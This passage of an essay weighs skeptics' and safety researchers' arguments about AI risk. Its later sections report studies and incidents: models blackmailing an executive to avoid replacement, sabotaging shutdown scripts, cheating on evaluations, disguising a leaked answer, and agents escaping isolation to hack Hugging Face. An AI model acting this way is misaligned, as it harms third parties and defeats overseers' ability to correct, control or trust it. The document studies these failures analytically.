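The same division shows how little the shortcut experiments alone could lower the risk estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that general AI has a 60% chance of arriving within fifty years if scaling works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and that its arrival would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who is 20% confident in scaling gets a total risk of 2.8%. After the finding that lowers their confidence to 17%, they get 2.7%. Even if they gave up on scaling altogether, their estimate would still be 2%, because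 people might find another method. A skeptic could reasonably put the chance of another method much lower than 20% and get a bigger drop. But that would be a judgement about how fast researchers have new ideas, which tests on existing networks can't inform much.

The chance that general AI will arrive is zero only if it is impossible. Hardly any of the skeptics believed it was, but Russell pointed to a major report on AI and life in 2030, which claimed without argument that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had known all along there would never be a cure.

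### An asteroid in 2069

"Not urgent" is a more modest conclusion than "low risk", and it fits the skeptics' evidence better. Its most famous version is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act. People would start at once, because they couldn't know in advance how long the work would take. He also argued that, since governments and companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

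Muehlhauser had made the same argument. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI to arrive later than the average AI scientist expected. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought the work would take several decades.

The asteroid analogy shows that distance alone doesn't justify waiting, but not that early work would help. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass, and engineers know what it means to push it off course, but nobody in 2019 knew how a general AI would be built. Mitchell raised this objection, and Davis raised a version of it. He told Long that Russell's and Yudkowsky's approaches seemed "too clever by half" and not aimed at the real problems. He also said that work on AI is an aspect of work on AI safety, which suggests that a researcher who wanted safe machines might do best to work on making them understand things.

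Yudkowsky replied that researchers already had useful problems to work on, and cited three research agendas written between 2014 and 2016. One was mostly by people at Google and OpenAI who worked on the networks the skeptics were criticising. He suspected that many people who said nothing could be done had never spent two hours trying to think of something.

Marcus and Mitchell also feared that talk of superintelligence would distract people from the faults of systems already in use. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, worried about the field's survival and wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Talk of demons and robot uprisings adds to the hype because it makes AI sound nearly all-powerful to the public.

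How much this matters depends on how much attention people were asking for. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Alexander compared the statements of well-known skeptics and believers and found that both groups wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and neither wanted to panic or ban research. He quoted LeCun, one of the skeptics, saying that even a very unlikely and very distant risk was worth thinking about and preparing for. Alexander was on the believers' side, so he had some interest in finding agreement. He also admitted that the two groups still disagreed about whether people could deal with the danger when they came to it or whether AI might advance too suddenly for that.

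Yudkowsky suggested that those who preferred to wait spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could for making a general AI safe, assuming if necessary that it would resemble current technology. He thought they should then publish the plan even though it wasn't good enough, and that the embarrassment would do them good.

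## Would a machine with common sense also have safe goals?

Davis had published a plan of this sort three years before Yudkowsky asked for one. His 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes a rule for controlling a superintelligent machine and gives several reasons to think this would not be especially hard. If sound, these reasons hold whether general AI is ten years away or two hundred, and most of his one-in-a-hundred estimate depends on them.

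He and Mitchell both expected a machine with common sense to recognize that the disasters Bostrom described would be foolish, but Mitchell reached that view from an account of how minds acquire goals.

### Admirable people, now dead

In Bostrom's best-known disaster scenario, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole galaxy into paperclips. Asking for exactly one million doesn't help, because the machine then uses up the universe's resources checking its count. It does this damage because nobody has told it what matters besides its goal, not out of malice.

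Bostrom thought that teaching a machine ethics would be hard enough to occupy some of the next generation's best mathematicians, since a programmer would have to define moral terms all the way down to the machine's basic operations. Davis replied that people used to argue against machine intelligence in the same way. Bostrom assumed that researchers would solve computer vision, and Davis asked why they could not solve ethics too. Davis considered an ordinary understanding of ethics one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine needs this understanding to follow a story, and would also need it to manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, because a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. Once a machine understands human morality, Davis found it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting the machine to follow it.

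Under Davis's rule, someone chooses a collection of admirable people who have died, and whose biographies the machine has read, and instructs it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living people. Davis liked the rule because it is easy to explain and resembles one of the ways people learn morals. He offered it only as a minimum standard that would stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving us. He admitted that nobody could use it until a machine had a very powerful understanding of the world, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

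Bostrom wanted the machine to find a better morality than ours. Davis thought this was dangerous because a superintelligence might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are odious vermin. He wrote that we would be entitled to object even if the true theory of ethics supported that judgment. He would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

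When Davis spoke to AI Impacts in 2019, he relied more on common sense. He argued that a machine that had it would see no point in turning the world into paperclips or committing mass murder to fetch the milk. He also said that designers could build moral rules into robots when the need arose. Philosophers had not solved ethics in 2,000 years, but he thought machines only had to understand it well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things".

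Davis makes two claims here. The first is that common sense would by itself turn a machine away from terrible plans. The second is that designers could use a machine's understanding of morality to give it decent rules. Someone could reject the first claim and still accept the second.

### Pointless to whom?

The usual reply to the claim about common sense is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) describes in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis allows for a brilliant agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

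Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts about people would not by itself make a machine care about them. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine might fall short of some high standard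 of rationality that includes being moral and still plan well enough to be dangerous.

Davis is judging by human purposes when he says that a world full of paperclips has no point, and a machine would judge the same way if it had those purposes. But a machine whose only final goal was paperclips could know exactly why people found its plan horrible and still have no reason to drop it. Similarly, Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. Rodney Brooks had said that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the program may well understand them, but they are not problems for its objective.

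I think this is enough to defeat the claim that common sense guarantees safe goals.

It is a much weaker objection to the claim about designers. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Davis could accept that every point on the graph is possible and answer that engineers will build machines from the safe part of it. The way a machine acquires its intelligence might also make some goals much more likely than others.

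### Asking the machine for the answer

Rob Bensinger addressed the claim about designers in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen, but complained that it exaggerated Bostrom's views. For instance, Bostrom had never said that building a generally intelligent machine was easy.

Bensinger repeated that a machine could understand morality without becoming moral, just as you can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. On the comparison with vision, he argued that researchers don't need to solve every problem in AI before they build a general AI, because a blind machine that was very good at computer science might work out vision for them.

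Bensinger gives three reasons not to expect a machine with common sense to work out ethics too. People can easily see whether a vision program is improving, but they disagree about ethics and would struggle to grade a machine's answers. Faulty ethics also don't make a machine less powerful, so nothing pushes it from a partial solution to a complete one. And if the programmers ask the machine what morality requires, they can trust its reply only if they have already made it fairly trustworthy.

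Bensinger applied this to a version of Davis's rule in which the machine does what Gandhi would want. If programmers write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the machine can understand the words, something else has to keep it safe in the meantime. Bensinger did like the idea of basing the rule on dead people's preferences, and Bostrom had recommended tying a machine's values to something fixed at a particular time. But Bensinger suspected the rule still had loopholes.

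*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, another reply, describes a loophole in a simpler rule that a machine must not do anything it considers immoral. Such a machine could build a second one with slightly weaker scruples, which many people might call foolish but not wrong. The reply calls Davis's rule more interesting and a welcome contribution, but questions whether anyone can say what the admirable dead would have thought of things like tiny robots that give painkillers to wild animals.

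Bensinger's argument is good, but it assumes that the machine becomes excellent at programming while it still understands human values poorly, and that people have to specify those values in code. Those were natural assumptions in 2015, when nobody could give a general-purpose program its instructions in plain English.

### Elephants and mice

Davis also doubted that a badly behaved machine would be powerful enough to do much. Bostrom compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice. A comparatively small increase in brain size had brought humans spectacular power, but the much larger increase before it had not done the same for our ancestors. He was not impressed by speed either, and wrote that a machine can do everything a machine ten times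 as fast can do if you wait ten times as long.

MIRI's reply is that saving time is exactly what makes speed dangerous. Bostrom had noted that transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire. Suppose some artificial scientists were no cleverer than human ones but thought a million times faster. In one hour they would get through

$$\frac{10^6\ \text{hours}}{24\times 365\ \text{hours per year}}\approx 114\ \text{years}$$

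of thinking, and in three months about 250,000 years.

Davis's remark about speed does seem wrong wherever people are competing. The *Comments* give the example of a potion that lets a company's employees work ten times as fast. That company would soon overwhelm its rivals, unless they got the potion too. But the figure of a million describes what physics allows, and comparing the speed of components doesn't show how many steps a machine needs for each thought. Bensinger also conceded that a discovery which depends on a new particle accelerator has to wait until someone builds it, so how much a machine gains from thinking faster depends on how much of its work it can do by thinking.

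In the interview, Davis gave an example that counts against part of his own case. He said it would be foolish to build robots that could reproduce themselves cheaply, for the same reason that it was foolish to bring rabbits to Australia. Such robots wouldn't need to be intelligent to do harm. So he accepted that a machine without common sense could be dangerous, though he thought the problem would be more like a pest than a tyrant.

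### The robot that fetches the coffee

Davis wanted people to be able to turn off a machine that went wrong. He proposed building a device into the robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal. He also wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run the power grid and the nuclear weapons, so that a general AI would never have direct control of either.

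Russell thought an off switch would fail against a superintelligent machine because the machine would anticipate it. Even without any fear of death, the machine would have a reason to resist, since it couldn't achieve its objective once somebody had switched it off. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Another such intermediate goal is preventing anyone from changing their final goals, which would make it harder for designers to correct a mistake later.

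Russell debated this publicly in 2019 with Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article saying that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a very simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

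If the coffee is worth 1 and the robot has a chance $p$ of being switched off, ignoring the button gives it an expected reward of $1-p$. Pressing the button first gives it 1, which is better however small $p$ is. The robot would therefore press the button even if nobody had programmed it with hatred or a love of power.

LeCun answered that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without any safeguards. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes. In the model, a safeguard might be a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, which reduces the reward for pressing it to $1-c$. The robot then leaves the person alone whenever $c$ is larger than $p$. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If there is a chance $r$ that retaliation stops the robot, pressing the button is worth $1-r$, and the robot gains from it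 only when $r$ is smaller than $p$.

Russell replied, correctly, that he had only said what was optimal in the model as he had defined it. But LeCun and Zador were asking whether anyone would build a machine like the one in the model, which matters more for the risk. The penalty LeCun proposed would cover only what the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for harming the person can still lock the kitchen door. Zador more or less gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

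LeCun and Russell also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. LeCun thought this showed that people can change a bad objective once they notice the harm. Russell took it as proof that competent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. Both readings are fair. Facebook could make the change because its software had no way to prevent it, and the two men disagreed about whether that would still be true of a more capable system.

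The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given the stakes. That may be too generous, since nobody had argued for any figure. TurnTrout, a blog on AI alignment, later complained that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine will learn to seek it. Neither a toy model nor a remark about brakes can establish either probability.

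Russell's own solution, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is to build a machine that must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, rather than give it fixed objectives. An invented example shows why this might help. A robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking her, the expected value is $0.6\times 10-0.4\times 10=2$. If it lets her decide, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will switch the robot off if the plan is bad, and the expected value rises to $0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6$. The robot therefore does better by its own standard if its off switch works. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain about its plan, and shrinks if the owner judges badly.

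Davis disliked this approach, but like his rule about the dead, it makes the machine's goal depend on what certain people want or would have wanted, instead of on a list a programmer has to complete. Both also require a machine that understands people rather well.

### Goals that grow

Mitchell rejected the idea, common to most of these stories, that somebody puts a goal into a machine. In her 2019 op-ed, she argued that a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop along with its other qualities, as ours do, because the machine would be embedded in human society and culture. Its common sense, values and social judgment would then temper how it pursued those objectives. She thought general intelligence could not exist without these qualities. If so, the paperclip machine could not exist, because it is supposed to be generally intelligent but lack them.

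She indirectly supports this by citing Hofstadter's question of whether a thinking computer could add fast, which suggests that a machine with general intelligence may not keep all of a computer's other abilities. Large language models (LLMs) have since proved Hofstadter partly right. They run on chips that perform trillions of multiplications a second, yet they often get the product of two long numbers wrong if they have to answer immediately. But they can write and run a short program to calculate the product, and being bad at mental arithmetic doesn't make a system's goals safer.

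Mitchell's argument has an obvious difficulty, since people grow up in human society too and some of them become swindlers or tyrants. They often have plenty of common sense and social judgment, and use both to get what they want. Her premise may also be more alarming than she intended. If designers can't easily insert or align a machine's objectives, they can't easily give it good ones either, and would have to hope that its upbringing went well.

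Russell and Mitchell debated the risk from AI on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time, and Russell spoke in favour. In the account by the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then touched his food and his family. Mitchell argued partly that true AI is far off, saying that seventy years of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought.

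According to another account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down everything that people value. The account suggests that they used the word "intelligent" differently. Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards many kinds of goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful.

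If that is what Mitchell meant, her conclusion is true by definition and doesn't reassure anyone. Even if we agreed not to call the paperclip machine intelligent, we would still want to know whether somebody might build it. But she can also be read as claiming that no system could become so good at planning without also acquiring human values. On that reading, she and Russell disagree about something that evidence could help resolve.

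A reader's comment under the same account argues that a capable machine would probably be good at distinguishing what people mean from what they literally say, but wouldn't necessarily go back over its own training and correct its makers' mistakes. Similarly, an adult may understand what his parents wanted him to want and still prefer something else.

### Knowing the norm and following it

LLMs offer a partial test, because they have much of the knowledge that Davis and Mitchell had in mind. An LLM can explain why a robot shouldn't kill anyone for the sake of coffee. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly above that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". These ratings make it hard to argue that such a system has no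 idea what people consider moral, though they don't prove that its ethics are sound.

This favours Davis on the question of whether machines can learn ethics. It also weakens the case for the order of events that Bensinger feared, because LLMs picked up human norms from much the same text that taught them to program, without anyone having to define "Gandhi" in code. Anyone can now type Davis's rule about the admirable dead into an LLM in plain English, and it can predict fairly well what those people would have disapproved of. Mitchell has been more cautious than Davis about how easy ethics is for machines. In a later column quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, she wrote that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones, and that notions such as kindness depend heavily on context.

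Getting a model to act on what it knows has turned out to be a separate problem. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had sixteen models handle a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Some noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it.

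Palisade Research tested a situation closer to the off-switch dispute in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

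That looks a lot like Russell's coffee robot, and a follow-up study suggests the comparison is apt. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined another model's reasoning in the same set-up and found no sign that it valued its own survival. It was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting, and so did o3. So the behaviour arose from the task rather than from an instinct, roughly as Russell had predicted, and a clearer instruction fixed it, roughly as LeCun had predicted.

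These experiments refute the idea that a system which understands a norm will reliably follow it. They don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, since the blackmail scenario was artificial, with the incriminating emails placed where the model would find them and few other ways for it to avoid replacement. They also don't show that later systems will be worse, since developers can train against a failure once they have seen it. A defender of Davis might add that the models of 2025 still lacked real common sense, and that a machine with it would behave better. But without a test of common sense other than good behaviour, that claim becomes true by definition, as Mitchell's risked becoming in the debate with Russell.

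Another result from the Anthropic study bears on Bensinger's worry that progress in ethics would be hard to observe. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real and in 6.5% when it said it was being tested.

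## Can a system that relies on shortcuts still be dangerous?

The skeptics and the safety researchers agreed that a machine doesn't have to be highly intelligent to do harm. Near the end of her 2018 op-ed, Mitchell quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written in 2015 that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Her own examples were an airport security system that keeps you off a flight because it mistakes your face for a criminal's, and a self-driving car that, in unusual light, fails to detect you stepping into the road. In both cases, people have given a program more authority than it can handle. They could take some of it back or wait until the program understands more.

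Safety researchers considered the same failures small examples of a problem that better programs would also have. Training reinforces whatever raises a measure of success, whether or not it serves the measure's purpose. If these researchers are right, a more capable system may do more harm, because it can find more ways to raise the measure.

### From reading a cue to producing one

A classifier can rely on a shortcut, but it can't do anything to make the shortcut pay. Take the network that recognised cows well on grass and badly on a beach. Its builders choose the photographs, and the computer adjusts the network $f$ to raise its average score on them,

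$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{score}(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the collection they come from. The network's answers have no effect on $D$. If a photograph has no grass in it, the network gets the cow wrong and moves on to the next one.

Now suppose that engineers put this network in a drone that is supposed to find cows, and give the drone a point whenever the network labels a picture "cow". (The drone is an invented example.) They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and the computer makes those that led to more reward more likely. Training now raises

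$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the drone chooses its actions, $\tau$ is the course of events that follows, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The policy appears under the expectation because the drone's own behaviour determines which photographs the network receives. If finding a cow takes ten minutes and photographing an empty meadow takes a second, training will favour meadows.

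This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. The network's mistake about grass used to lower its score whenever the grass was missing, but in the drone the same mistake earns points, and a drone that flies better will earn more of them. A network that recognised cows rather than grass would close this loophole, but the drone could still raise its score by photographing one cow a thousand times.

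### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an early real case, in which a program was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the program raced.

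The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Jia and Liang had to alter a test before the reading systems they studied failed it, but the boat-racing program failed at racing in the ordinary game. Anyone who looked only at its score would have thought it was doing better than people.

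Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, which means paying a program for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Such payments can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means giving each situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and paying only for changes in that value. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the payments over a whole run then add up to

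$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

so a boat that circles back to where it started earns nothing for the circle.

A careful engineer could therefore have prevented this failure, much as LeCun would say. But care may not always be enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* treats a stand-in measure as safe to optimise if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering what it stands for. If a system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a stand-in is safe only when it or the measure it stands for is constant, leaving aside pairs that rank all policies in the same order. A constant measure gives training nothing to improve. However, useful safe pairs do exist when the choice of policies is finite, and training may never find a harmful change even where one exists.

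The program had no idea what a race was, as a skeptic could fairly point out. But knowing might not have helped, because circling would still have earned a higher score.

### The coin at the end of the level

The boat's designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a program can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct.

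Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, one of the video games Gwern had cited as evidence that training on more levels produces real skill. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the program on levels with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, just as shape and position had both separated the stars from the moons.

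This differs from A3C's trouble with the raised Breakout paddle, where the program seems to have lost much of its ability to play. Langosco and colleagues call that a failure of capability. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is low in the new setting although the behaviour still looks like the skilled pursuit of some goal. Formally, they require that

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

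on average, where $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the observed behaviour if it came from an agent pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal. A "goal" in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the program to want anything.

In another of their games, the program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the program often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a way to open chests. In a third game, the program was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested with a red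 line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials), and it's hard to call that a mistake, since nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures might be more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world makes the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. The skeptics wanted machines to understand the world better. On this argument, that could make the machines more dangerous, unless learning about the world also corrected their goals, as Davis and Mitchell expected.

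The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that corrected the goal using only the new levels, with no information about reward. The same paper shows that a program can ignore the coin and still collect it. The ordinary program got the coin about 59% of the time in the paper's tests, but a baseline program got it 55.5% of the time, so the ordinary program probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

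Training on many different levels made the CoinRun program skilled but did not correct its goal. Researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin, and they knew to vary its position because they had built that cue into the levels. Someone who trains a model on millions of real tasks has no list of the cues that happen to correlate with success.

### How often large models cheat

All of these programs played games. Researchers have since measured similar behaviour in LLMs that carry out long tasks on a computer.

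*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It counts as cheating any shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives some of the rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs are independent, the margin of error for each rate is about three percentage points ($1.96\sqrt{0.126\times 0.874/475}\approx 0.03$), so the differences between the three OpenAI models mean very little.

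According to CyberScoop, AISI found that more capable models were neither more nor less inclined to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are to blame. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they called it wrong less than half the time.

Other evidence suggests that cheating increases with capability. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because when cheating is the only way to pass, the rate depends partly on how good a model is at finding a way to cheat.

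METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An agent here is a copy of a model that takes actions on a computer to complete a task. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents overreaching or deceiving their operators, and that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. In one incident, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so the result would not look suspiciously precise.

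The 16% is a share of the successful runs, so the share of all runs could be much lower. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR collected the 44 incidents from published documents, private reports by companies and its own tests, so they aren't a rate.

### An examiner who did not exist

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, the model has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

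OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet, but some got around both restrictions through shared software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

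Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved their score.

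METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers, while OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver. The evidence is consistent with both views. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. However, METR had AI agents do this sorting and did not have time to check it carefully.

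Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did.

This looks like the boat race in a more complicated setting, and OpenAI's review of the models' training supports the comparison. During training, OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. Such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

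But the agents in July already had everything their real score required. They were trying to satisfy an examiner who did not exist, not to maximise that score. That seems closer to CoinRun, where a habit that had earned reward in training persisted after it stopped doing so. Some of their behaviour fits neither pattern well. METR found that a number of agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. OpenAI traces only the unauthorised messaging to training, and thinks the habit came from exercises in which models were meant to work together.

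Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### Bad engineering or bad goals

None of these events was a catastrophe, and all of them happened during tests. OpenAI had set its agents to work on hacking, given them impossible tasks and very large budgets, and turned off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. It calls the incident "an outlier scenario".

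There is a good case that the Hugging Face breach was the kind of engineering failure Davis and Mitchell had warned about. Davis had asked engineers to plan for failures, but nobody had planned for this one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack when it happened. The company says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, if it had been running.

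Domingos's remark fits this case less well. The agents were foolish enough to spend days trying to deal with an imaginary check, but they were also skilled enough to break into a well-defended company, and a more stupid system would have done less damage.

Some observers think the engineering account misses the point. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company sees the problem as "mostly prosaic". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident a major warning shot. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted her piece, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. Safety researchers could accept that explanation, since Russell's coffee robot also resists being switched off only because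 it is trying to fetch the coffee.

Everyone agrees that OpenAI's precautions failed, but they disagree about whether ordinary engineering can keep up as models improve. Several kinds of evidence would help answer that question.

If models cheat because they don't understand what people want, cheating should become rarer as their understanding improves. It should persist or become harder to detect if the cause is training that rewards the wrong things. So far, AISI has found no relation between cheating and capability, and cheating increased with capability in the experiment with impossible benchmarks. Neither result shows the decline a skeptic would hope for, though both studies covered few models over a short time.

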